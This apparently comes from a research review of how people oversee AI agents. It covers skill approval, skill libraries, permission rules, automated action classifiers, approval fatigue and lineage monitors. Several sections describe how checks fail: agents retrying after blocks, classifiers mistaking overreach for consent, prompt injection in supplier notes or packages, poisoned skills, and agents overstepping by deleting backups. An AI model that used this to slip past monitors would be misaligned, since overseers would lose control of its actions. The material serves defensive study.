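A manager's approval of a plan covers one task, but the agent may reuse the skills from that plan in hundreds of later tasks. Approving a skill could therefore save much more attention than approving a plan, but a mistaken approval could also do much more damage. People can approve or reject a skill while the agent is learning it, when the agent stores it in a library, or before the agent reuses it.

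### Shaping skills while the agent learns them

Skill discovery rewards an agent for behaviour that is distinctive or far-reaching, whether or not anybody wants it. Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2025), in *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, add human preferences to that reward. At each step, their agent earns

r = α · r_Ha + r_DSD

Here r_DSD is the reward for travelling far in the direction of the skill code, as in the method of Park and colleagues. The term r_Ha is a learned estimate of how much people like the step, and α sets the weight of that estimate.

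To learn r_Ha, the system shows a person two short clips of the agent's behaviour and asks which is better. It assumes that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

R₁ and R₂ are the sums of r_Ha over the first and second clips. If they are 2 and 1, the model predicts that people will prefer the first clip 73% of the time. Training adjusts r_Ha until its predictions fit the choices people made.

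Suppose the cloud-bill agent can either archive an old file or delete it. Archiving moves the agent 0.6 in the direction of its skill code, and deleting moves it 0.9. People dislike the deletion, so r_Ha is 0 for archiving and −0.5 for deleting. With α = 0.5, deleting still earns a higher total reward (0.65 against 0.6). With α = 1, deleting earns only 0.4, so the agent learns to archive. The preference only lowers the reward for deleting, so a large enough distance reward can outweigh it.

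A higher α produces skills that people like better but cover less of the environment. Because nobody knows the best value in advance, the researchers also trained a version that takes α as an input, which lets a user set it after training. At α = 0, this version behaves much like an agent trained without preferences, so anyone who can change the setting can still get the careless skills.

In the main test, a simulated agent moved around a circular room with four hazardous areas. After it had learned its skills, a higher-level controller used them to pursue 1,000 random goals, with no information about the hazards and no safety term in its reward. It reached 98.5% of the goals at an average safety cost of 6.7. With skills from an earlier distance-maximising method that ignores preferences, it reached 99.5% at an average safety cost of 12.01. Using preferences to learn the skills therefore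 reduced the safety cost by 44% with almost no loss of ability.

Having people judge the whole path helped. An earlier method by the same researchers used preferences only to choose where skills should end up, and its agent sometimes took an undesirable route to a desirable place.

The feedback comes late, however, because people can compare only behaviour the agent has already produced. Training also starts with the preference reward switched off, because the agent's early movements are too aimless to be worth comparing. These delays do no harm in a simulator, but on a company's real servers people could object to a deletion only after it had happened.

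The amount of feedback also matters. With only 40 comparisons, the skills were about as poorly aligned as those learned without preferences. Nearly all the comparisons came from a program that scored the clips with a known reward. The researchers also made 1,400 comparisons themselves in an hour and used them to train a stand-in for a person. The results were similar but noisier.

### Having people name the skills

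Comparisons are inefficient when an agent has many kinds of skill. Asking someone whether running is better than jumping reveals little about how to do either. In *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, the same three researchers instead ask people to label one clip at a time, either with a category such as "running" or as irrelevant.

Let |C| be the number of categories, including one for everything irrelevant, and let p be the chance that a random clip is irrelevant. The researchers assume that the other clips are spread evenly over the |C| − 1 relevant categories. A label is informative about a relevant category whenever the clip belongs to one:

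P(label is informative) = 1 − p

A comparison has to concern one chosen category, such as running. It is informative if the first clip shows running and the second shows something else:

P(comparison is informative) = q(1 − q), where q = (1 − p)/(|C| − 1)

As the number of categories |C| grows, q shrinks in proportion to 1/|C| and 1 − q approaches 1, so the probability that a comparison is informative falls as 1/|C|. If half of all clips are irrelevant, a comparison is informative 19% of the time with 3 categories and 3% of the time with 17, while a label is informative 50% of the time with any number of categories.

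Labels lose much of this advantage if nearly every clip is irrelevant. When the researchers picked clips of a simulated hopping robot at random, only 2% were relevant. They therefore had the system predict how people would label each clip and discard those it predicted they would call irrelevant. This raised the relevant share above half for every robot. But the filter also hides behaviour that fits none of the known categories, including any unforeseen and dangerous skill.

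Each skill code includes a slot for one of the categories, and the agent gets more reward when a predictor trained on the labels assigns its behaviour to that category, so the skills have human names from the start. But careful and reckless running would both be labelled "running", so an overseer who cares about the difference would need finer categories or comparisons within one category.

A program also supplied most of these labels. In a small navigation test, the researchers gave 400 labels themselves in about 20 minutes and disagreed with the program 30% of the time. An important reason was that they often accepted paths that came close to a target area without entering it. The resulting skills looked much the same, but such leniency could cause harm if the boundary separated test servers from production.

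### Constraints and combinations

An older approach needs no human judgement during training. Jain, Khetarpal and Precup (2018), in *Safe Option-Critic*, modify the option-critic so that it penalises options with unpredictable results. The agent maximises

expected reward − ψ · E[δ²]

where δ is the difference between the value the agent expected and the value it then found, E is the average, and ψ sets the size of the penalty. The researchers tested this in a four-room grid with some slippery cells. Entering one gave a random reward between −15 and 15, with the same average as an ordinary cell. An agent that cares only about average reward has no reason to avoid these cells, but with the penalty it learned to do so.

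The method uses surprise as a sign of danger, so it misses harm that happens reliably. If an option deletes old backups every time and always saves the same amount of money, both δ and the penalty are close to zero.

An agent might combine individually safe skills in a harmful way. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) studied this with a simulated crowd whose members had different goals but all wanted to avoid the same unsafe actions. Lin and Brown froze skills learned from the crowd's preferences, then trained a higher-level controller to combine them for new tasks. The controller's reward ignored safety, but the controller caused only 2% to 3% as many violations as agents trained on the task reward alone. It also earned over 90% of the reward of a method that was given the safety rule.

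Lin and Brown prove that any combination of the skills is safe if each skill is optimal for the preferences behind it and those preferences come from unlimited data. As the skills get worse, they can rule out fewer violations. They define safety as avoiding forbidden actions in particular states, so their proof doesn't cover permitted skills that are harmful only in combination. For example, the cloud-bill agent might use one skill to move all backups to cheap storage and another to empty cheap storage at the end of the month.

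### Reviewing skills that agents write and share

A language-model agent usually stores its skills as text or code, so an engineer can read one before the agent reuses it. *Skill1* (2026), which presents a method for learning such skills, recommends human oversight because the behaviour of agents that accumulate skills may be hard to predict or audit. Mistakes in stored skills also last longer than other mistakes. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) points out that a mistake in a single task disappears, and developers can undo a bad training update, but a corrupted skill in a shared library spreads.

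In an example from *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a user asks a coding agent to write a Git hook, a small program that runs automatically when developers save or share code. The hook sends private configuration files to another server, and the user asks the agent to save it as the standard hook. Many tasks later, in a new session, somebody asks only for the standard hooks, and the agent installs one that leaks the files.

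The researchers tested 21 combinations of an agent and a method for learning skills. Each went through 25 series of tasks that alternated between malicious and harmless work. Each series ended with three harmless tasks in a new session, with only the skill library carried over. All 21 combinations stored unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them in the final session, and 15 did harm there. When the researchers replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, the average share of final-session tasks that resulted in harm fell from 13.1% to 1.5%.

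These rates would probably be lower in ordinary use, where malicious requests are rarer. The agents also all ran on one model, MiniMax-M2.7, which carried out between 44% and 65% of the malicious tasks even when it couldn't learn skills. A model that refused more of them would have fewer unsafe procedures to store.

An unsafe skill can also remain in a library without causing harm. One combination produced very general unsafe skills that the agent never retrieved in the final session. A person who monitored only the agent's behaviour in that session would have seen nothing wrong, so somebody has to inspect the library too.

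Mao and colleagues propose a system called SafeEvolve for vetting agents' skills. When an agent writes a skill, a language model scores its risk and marks the unsafe passages. A second component can delete or narrow those passages but can't add anything. If no edit lowers the risk, the skill still enters the library with a warning attached. That would be a natural point to ask a person. Later, the system ranks skills by usefulness minus risk and retires those that repeatedly appear in harmful runs. A variant, SafeEvolve-UP, also tests whether an edited skill still works on harmless tasks before accepting it.

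The researchers compared these systems with two existing security tools, SecureClaw and ClawKeeper, and with a version of SafeEvolve that considered only usefulness. The table shows the results in the final session for one agent, averaged over two learning methods:

| Protection | Retrieved an unsafe skill | Did harm | Completed the harmless task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 21.3% | 53.3% |
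| Usefulness only | 30.7% | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| ClawKeeper | 25.3% | 7.3% | 59.3% |
| SecureClaw | 24.7% | 4.7% | 60.0% |
| SafeEvolve | 8.7% | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 11.3% | 5.3% | 52.0% |

SafeEvolve was clearly the best at keeping unsafe skills out of use. With it, the agent still caused actual harm in six of 150 runs (4.0%), only one fewer than with SecureClaw (4.7%). SecureClaw also let the agent complete many more tasks, but it left unsafe skills in circulation, and these might do harm in tasks that the test didn't include.

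Skills from strangers pose a similar problem. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) examined 31,132 skills collected from two online marketplaces in December 2025. According to *SkillProbe* (2026), that study found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of them, and skills with executable scripts were 2.12 times more likely to have one. *SkillProbe* adds that the study did not examine what happens when an agent chains several skills.

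Marketplaces run automatic scanners, but these give different estimates of how many skills are malicious. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) report in *Context Matters* that scanners flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23.0% on Skills.sh and 6.0% on SkillsDirectory. A reviewer who followed ClawHub's warnings would have to inspect nearly half of its skills.

Many of these alarms are probably false. A skill that reads passwords and contacts a server looks alarming by itself but may be a normal part of a program for managing servers. Holzbauer and colleagues therefore checked whether each of 2,887 flagged skills fitted the software project it came from. Only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. Their check was designed to detect malice, so it doesn't contradict the 26.1% figure, which includes weaknesses caused by carelessness. It could also miss a malicious skill if an attacker built a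 plausible project around it.

The same researchers found 121 skills, listed on two marketplaces, whose contents were stored in seven abandoned projects. An attacker could take over such a project and replace a skill while its listing stayed the same, so no single inspection can remove the risk. Users had installed one of the affected skills more than 1,000 times.

Here too, a digest like Gu and Zhu's would tie an approval to a skill's exact contents. When the contents change, an engineer can compare the two versions. For retire-idle-server, the engineer would have seen April's new line about small disks, which is easier to miss when rereading the whole skill. Tests should also check that the backup exists, not just that the server is gone.

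### What a clean test record proves

Suppose an engineer runs the March version of retire-idle-server 300 times and sees no harm. If the chance of harm in each run is h and the runs are independent, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − h)³⁰⁰. The engineer can find the highest plausible value of h by setting this to 5%:

(1 − h)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so h = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The engineer can then say with 95% confidence that the skill does harm in at most about 1% of runs. That limit may be reasonable for a skill that resizes a test server, but it is high for one that deletes disks. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean trials, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean trials.

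The test is also less reassuring when it is applied to many skills. A skill that does harm in 1% of runs has a 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9% chance of passing. If an agent writes 100 such skills, about five will enter the library with perfect records.

The bound applies only to the version that the engineer tested. If the agent revises the skill after 200 trials, only the next 100 count for the new version, and the bound rises to about 3%. If the agent revises the skill every few runs, no version goes through enough trials. Replacing the model that interprets a written skill also restarts the count, even if the text stays the same.

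The tests must also resemble real use. Suppose that 5% of real runs involve small disks and none of the 300 trials did. The trials then provide no evidence about small disks, and in the worst case the skill does harm on every one. The overall rate of harm could be

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 100% ≈ 6%

One remedy is to let a skill start only in the kinds of state where it has a good record, which restores a version of the start set I. *SkillHarness* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) has agents learn these limits from experience. The system stores with each skill what worked, what failed and which conditions must hold before the skill can run. For example, a condition may require the user's consent before the agent submits personal data. If a condition doesn't hold, the agent sets the skill aside and works out its next action from scratch.

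One study checked the skills that agents had taught themselves on a set of web tasks against the test's safety rules. With two earlier methods, which learn mainly from successful attempts, 12 of 16 skills and 17 of 39 skills broke the rules. With a method that learns limits on when to use a skill, only 1 of 46 did. In a separate test, attackers planted instructions on web pages. Removing the limits raised the share of successful attacks from 1.2% to 10.8%, while removing the stored code changed nothing, so the record of when to use a skill mattered more than the saved procedure.

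The limits cover only dangers the agent met while learning. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that unfamiliar attacks can still get past the limits. If the agent had never seen a backup fail on a small disk, it would have no reason to store a condition about small disks.

### Standing permissions

A user can also approve future uses of a skill or command. In Claude Code, users do this with allow-rules, which let matching commands run without a permission prompt. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written such a rule for shell commands. It also reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules for an interpreter, such as one that allows anything beginning with "python". Anthropic doesn't specify whether these two shares refer to all users or only to those with a rule, so the share of rule-writers who give almost unlimited permission could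 be either nearly all or about half.

A rule that approves an interpreter such as Python permits nearly everything the user's account can do, even though it names only one program, because a Python program can delete files, send data over the internet or start other programs. Someone who writes the rule to stop being asked about harmless calculations has also approved erasing every disk the account can reach. Claude Code's automatic mode ignores such broad rules because they would let commands skip its safety check, but the rules apply again when the user leaves that mode.

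Rules about consequences might serve people better than rules about programs. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. The assigned tasks required 11 of these, and the other seven were overreach, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

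One group approved or refused every action. A second decided only the cases a model passed to them. The third began by setting a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

| Who decides | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
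| The user, for every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| A model, which refers some actions to the user | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| The user's own rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who decided every action. They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the model, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after a correction for multiple comparisons. Writing rules reduced the number of prompts but didn't reliably save time overall.

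The main reason is that most of the rules only told the agent to ask. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". People approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead when the agent asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Every action that involved private information was overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked all of them without hindering the task. Only 10 of 35 people chose "never" for private information, though they couldn't know beforehand what the agent would request.

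It is less clear why the rule-writers approved so much when asked. A "never" rule raises the approval rate for the remaining requests by removing ones that the person would probably have refused. But even counting the blocked requests, 60% of the overreach in this group went ahead, compared with 40% among people who decided every action. Perhaps the rule-writers felt that their rules had already dealt with the dangerous cases, but the experiment can't show this.

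The simulated day had no real consequences, and some of the overreach was mild. For example, most people in every group let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers might welcome. Yan also added participants to the group with rules after the random assignment, although the gap was slightly larger among the original participants.

Even a firm rule depends on software that recognises the actions it covers. Yan had a language model read the descriptions of 120 tools and sort them by consequence. In a simulation of "never" rules, the model's mistakes let through 14% of the tools that a rule should have blocked. An agent might therefore still have a tool that deletes things even if its user has forbidden deletion. The model also sorted tools rather than individual calls, so it couldn't distinguish a harmless Python calculation from a Python program that erases a disk.

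### Playbooks of skills that people define

Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman studied supervisory control, in which a person directs automated machines without operating them by hand. They proposed that supervisors use a playbook, as sports teams do. A coach can call a play by name because the players already know what it means. A supervisor calls a named play and can either leave the details to the machines or specify some details, such as the route.

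People define a play before any machine carries it out, so they can agree on its name, when it applies and how much it may vary. Someone who calls the play approves a known range of behaviour, unlike someone who approves a skill that an agent discovered. But people must write every play, and they may have none for a situation they didn't foresee.

A company could let its agent propose skills and have an engineer turn the useful ones into plays. For retire-idle-server, the engineer might approve only the March version, limit it to five servers a month, all outside production, and require a confirmed backup before each deletion. Software can check all four limits, so uses within them would not need the engineer's approval each time. A request to delete a sixth server, or to use the April version, would go back to the engineer.

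## Checking single actions before they run

The limits an engineer sets on retire-idle-server apply only when the agent uses that skill. Suppose the agent decides by itself to remove old backups. The plan doesn't mention this subgoal and no approved skill covers it, but the agent must still issue a delete command to remove a backup. Someone who checks every command before it runs can stop the deletion without knowing about the subgoal.

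This is the main argument for overseeing an agent at the lowest level. Commands also change the servers directly, which a plan or the name of a skill does not do. Because the harness can record each command, an overseer doesn't have to trust the agent's account of what it did.

But people can't check actions in more detail than the harness can log. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to approve "python3 setup.py", which looks routine even if the script contains hundreds of deletions. Wang and colleagues found that most products show users only the raw command, on one line, which gives them less information than a plan or a preview of the changes would.

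### Why it helps to be able to stop a skill midway

An overseer who watches single commands can also halt a skill that is already running. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) proved that an agent never does worse on average by keeping this possibility open, provided it values the alternatives correctly. As in the option-critic, Q(s, o) is the value of continuing option o from state s, and V(s) is the value of choosing again. Both assume here that the agent lets every later option finish. The agent interrupts the option whenever

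Q(s, o) < V(s)

To see why this can't hurt, suppose the agent applies the rule only to the option it is running now. In some runs the rule never applies, so nothing changes. In the others, the agent reaches a state where continuing is worth less than choosing again, so it chooses again and its expected reward goes up. The average reward over all runs therefore can't fall, and it rises if there is any chance of an interruption. The same argument applies to the next option and to each one after that, so an agent that always follows the rule does at least as well from every state as one that never does.

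For example, suppose retire-idle-server has stopped a server and a customer then tries to reach it. Continuing and deleting the disk might be worth 2, because it saves money but risks an outage, while choosing again and restarting the server might be worth 5. If this happens in one run in ten, being able to interrupt retire-idle-server is worth 0.1 × (5 − 2) = 0.3 per run on average.

Sutton and colleagues illustrated the theorem with a navigation task in which each of seven options led straight to a landmark. The agent took 600 steps to reach its goal when it completed every option, and 474 when it could switch options before reaching a landmark. The best possible route took 425. The theorem also holds if the agent uses only some of its opportunities to interrupt, so an overseer who checks only some of the commands still gains from each correct stop. *Average-Reward Learning and Planning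 with Options* (2021) extends the result to agents that maximise their average reward per step.

But the guarantee depends on accurate values. If the "customer" was only an automated web crawler and restarting the server is worth 1, stopping the skill loses 1 instead of gaining 3. *When Do Options Help?* (2026) points out that the theorem applies once the values are known, not while an agent is still estimating them from the states it happens to visit. Like reward-respecting subtasks, the rule also protects only what the reward measures.

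The theorem also assumes that checking takes no effort. That is nearly true for a program that has already calculated Q and V, but a person has to attend to each of the 600 commands.

### How well people judge commands

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on how well people check an agent's actions before they run. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic also tested the same commands on auto mode, a setting in which a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user.

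The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), while the automated check blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of them blocked, which is enough to work out the rest:

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved the command | 800 | 110 |

The testers would have added very little to the check. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%.

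The testers also did worse as sessions went on, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check stayed equally effective. Each tester faced just one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Those who clicked through prompts quickly may have been more likely to get past 50, which would exaggerate the decline.

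The 13.6% figure may not carry over to engineers guarding their own servers, who might be more careful. The testers weren't protecting their own projects, and they could reasonably have assumed that nothing in a test environment would do real damage.

Anthropic's experiment also didn't measure how often the testers or the check would block harmless commands, so a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

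Data from real use point in the same direction but are harder to interpret. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, but most of those commands are probably safe. Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

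However, users weren't assigned to a mode at random, and the percentages cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems had flagged one in 1,000 manual sessions but three in 1,000 auto mode sessions, the overall rates of serious harm would have been 6.3 per 100,000 manual sessions and 7.2 per 100,000 auto mode sessions, and manual approval would have looked safer.

### How an automated check works

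Claude Code decides what to do with each action in a fixed order, which Anthropic's *permission modes*, a page of its documentation, sets out in detail. In outline:

1. If an action matches a rule that people have written, the software allows it, refuses it or asks the user, with some exceptions for especially risky actions.
2. Most actions that only read data, or that edit files in the working folder, go ahead.
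3. A separate model, the classifier, reviews almost everything else.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and can try another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that an agent could otherwise talk the classifier into a bad decision, for instance by writing that the user had implicitly agreed. Malicious text on a web page could also influence the classifier. But the classifier therefore lacks some useful facts. If the cloud-bill agent asks to delete server 12, the classifier may be unable to tell whether the agent looked up that number or made it up.

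In the version Anthropic describes there, a quick first pass answered only yes or no and leaned towards blocking. It flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions. At that rate, it would flag about 51 of the cloud-bill agent's 600 commands. A second pass reasoned about the flagged actions and reduced false alarms to 0.4%, or two or three commands in 600.

The second pass also let through more of the dangerous actions. Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. The first pass alone missed 6.6% of them, while the two together missed 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate for the two passes together could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

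In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. Checking single actions therefore doesn't remove the problem of abstraction, because whoever judges a delete command still has to decide whether the instruction to "cut the cloud bill by 20%" authorises it.

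Claude Code lifts a block on a user's explicit consent only if the user names the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, and the approval normally covers only one action. Delegation needs a separate check because, to a subagent, an orchestrator's brief looks like a user's instruction. The classifier therefore reviews the brief before the subagent starts, and also reviews the subagent's actions and final report.

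Letting the agent try again after a block avoids many interruptions, but it also gives a harmful subgoal several chances. If each attempt independently had a 17% chance of getting past the classifier, at least one of three would succeed with probability

1 − 0.83³ ≈ 43%

In practice, an agent's attempts aren't independent, and it often finds a safer method, but the risk is a good reason to involve a person after a few attempts are blocked.

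*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar check for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex mostly works in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files it can change and blocks network access. A separate agent reviews only the actions that would cross this boundary. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox, and the reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720. After four of the seven refusals, Codex continued in a safer way, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Manual approval would have required 720 human decisions instead of three.

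The reviewer also refused 90.3% of synthetic test cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. But Trębacz and colleagues found ways to mislead it, and it never examines actions inside the sandbox. If the sandbox contained the company's only backups, the agent could delete them without review.

The programmer Simon Willison accepts that automated checks are better than asking people to confirm every few steps. But he notes that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent evidence. He is especially worried about attacks that look like normal work. For example, a software package might include instructions for the agent to fetch some files before running its tests, using a download tool that secretly steals data.

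### Accurate checks and unsafe tasks

A check can judge single actions well and still do little to make whole tasks safer. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) tested both in *OSGuard*, using agents that operate a desktop computer. In the first test, guardrail models received the user's instruction, the current state of the screen and a proposed action, and classified the action as allowed, unrelated to the task, or unsafe. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, agreed with human labels on 79.9% of 324 actions.

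For the second test, the researchers built 45 tasks in which an easy shortcut would do damage. They kept ordinary instructions but changed the surroundings. In one task, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube history from a browser that also contains the history of other websites, which the agent should preserve. The agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, could complete all the original versions of these tasks. The researchers ran it with and without the Gemini guardrail:

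| Result | Agent alone | Agent with guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the task safely | 28 (62.2%) | 28 (62.2%) |
| Completed the task but did damage | 17 (37.8%) | 15 (33.3%) |
| Stopped after repeated blocks | – | 2 (4.4%) |

The guardrail made one unsafe run safe and halted another, but it also halted a run that had been safe without it.

One reason is that the test of single actions included many easy cases. The guardrail classified every action from ordinary tasks correctly, but only half of those from the modified tasks (±13 percentage points). Traps that misled the agent often misled the guardrail too. The guardrail also judged each action without a record of the earlier ones, so it would tend to miss violations that emerge only from a sequence of actions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) addresses this problem.

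Newer models would probably do better on both tests, and 45 tasks are too few for a precise estimate. But a company that wants to know how much harm a check prevents should test the check on complete tasks, including some where the dangerous action looks like ordinary progress.

### How constant approving wears people down

Prompts can also make people worse at oversight. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarises the problem as "oversight degrades the overseer". Users answer a stream of requests while trying to finish their own work. Because most requests are routine, approving them becomes a habit, which researchers call approval fatigue. Users also gradually become less able to recognise a mistake, because the agent does the work that used to keep their skills and knowledge fresh. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation,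 since operators become less prepared to step in as the system can do more by itself.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that approvals from tired reviewers could also affect training, though they have not measured this effect. If developers treat an approval as a sign of success, agents may learn to write confident summaries and simple plans that people accept without much thought.

The evidence for the fatigue itself is better. Only 3 of the 16 participants in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They conclude that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, so software shouldn't treat it as a lasting preference.

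A larger study suggests that something similar happens when people review finished work. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code changes written by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they left 22% fewer comments on particular lines. Approval rose with experience rather than with the calendar date, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period. Both findings are some evidence against the explanation that reviewers had just learned that the agents' code was good.

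*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites Anthropic's data on agents in use, which suggest that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt agents more often. These users may be giving up routine approvals while keeping the right to stop a skill midway.

One response to fatigue is to ask people to make fewer, larger decisions. Mitchell and colleagues recommend reserving human attention for questions that need judgement, letting software check the rest, and presenting related actions for review as a batch. The cloud-bill agent could list the disks it wants to delete, with the date each was last used and the location of its backup. An engineer would then make one informed decision instead of answering a prompt for every disk. The company could also occasionally plant a known error in the list, much as Anthropic did with its testers,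 and give the engineer a break or more training if they miss it.

Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine, they argue, returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent asks for permission to act, and the person has to keep track of a whole plan as it unfolds. They also doubt that better explanations will be enough, because people seldom study explanations closely and may trust a wrong one.

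Larger decisions leave more room for this kind of influence. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 professional analysts work through a realistic data analysis with a coding agent. At each of four decisions, the agent made the best honest case for one of two defensible options, chosen by coin flip. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When they explained their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

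The agent's random preference settled most of the decisions, even though they were important, few in number, and made by experts. Following the agent wasn't necessarily a mistake, since both options were defensible. Claude Code's classifier avoids this kind of persuasion because it never receives the agent's arguments. People usually need some explanation to make a large decision, so Mitchell and colleagues suggest having them record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. For example, the engineer could mark which servers the company still needs before opening the agent's list of disks to delete.

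## Judging many actions together: consequences, summaries and traces

An engineer who reviews every command can still miss harm that comes only from how several commands combine. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues give an example. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. One supplier's note contains malicious instructions, which lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The user allows the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file has an ordinary name. But sending it would give the auditor the data that the user wanted to withhold.

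A cumulative violation is a breach of the user's instructions that is visible only in a sequence of actions. A transfer to a forbidden recipient is not cumulative, because the breach can be seen in the request itself.

An agent can also commit a cumulative violation without an attacker. Suppose the company has told the cloud-bill agent to keep customer records on the company's servers. The agent compresses a folder of old files, which happens to include customer records, into archive.zip. An hour later, it moves archive.zip to a cheaper storage provider. Both steps are reasonable ways to save money, and someone who sees only the second command can't tell what is in the archive.

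### Tracing where a file came from

Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks such connections. It records the commands the agent issues, with their arguments and effects, and ignores the agent's own account of them. From this record it builds a graph showing which files the agent derived from or copied to others, and who gained access to them.

Every file z has a lineage L(z), the set of sources behind it. If the agent reads files z₁ to z_k and then writes a new file z′, the monitor applies the rule

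L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(z_k)

The new file's lineage therefore includes the lineages of all the files the agent read. The lineage of archive.zip would include the customer records even if the agent renamed the archive twice. The rule is deliberately cautious and counts a file the agent read even if the agent copied nothing from it, so that the monitor never silently drops a sensitive source.

Lineage isn't enough to identify a violation, though. The totals that the auditor is supposed to receive also come from the raw invoice rows. The monitor therefore has to compare the way the agent made the file with the user's restriction. Before a consequential action, it works out what the action would do and returns one of three verdicts:

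- **Unknown**, if the record is too incomplete to establish the effect.
- **Violation**, if the effect would break the user's restriction.
- **Allowed**, in all other cases.

If the monitor had only two verdicts, it would have to treat missing evidence as proof of either safety or a breach. If a program the monitor couldn't observe had created archive.zip, either verdict would be a guess. A third verdict, "unknown", lets the company choose between blocking the transfer and asking someone to open the archive.

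The researchers tested the monitor on 120 scripted violations and 120 matching harmless cases. It identified 107 of the violations, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It also raised five false alarms. It caught 69 of the 80 cumulative violations, compared with 48 without the lineage links and only 16 without its running record of earlier steps.

The researchers also let the monitor block every action it judged to be a violation or unknown. With blocking, one small agent based on Llama-3.1-8B did something forbidden in 6 of 120 attacks, compared with 52 without it. The agent still completed 100 of 120 harmless tasks, down from 104. But when they withheld part of the record, the monitor caught only 51 of the 80 cumulative violations, and blocking unknown cases reduced harmless task completion to 76.7%. An agent that can run commands the recorder doesn't capture would cause the same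 problem.

### Showing reviewers the consequence

The same record can help a person decide. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse an agent's requests. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces and judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, for 960 decisions in all.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
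| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's restriction and a full log in time order as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

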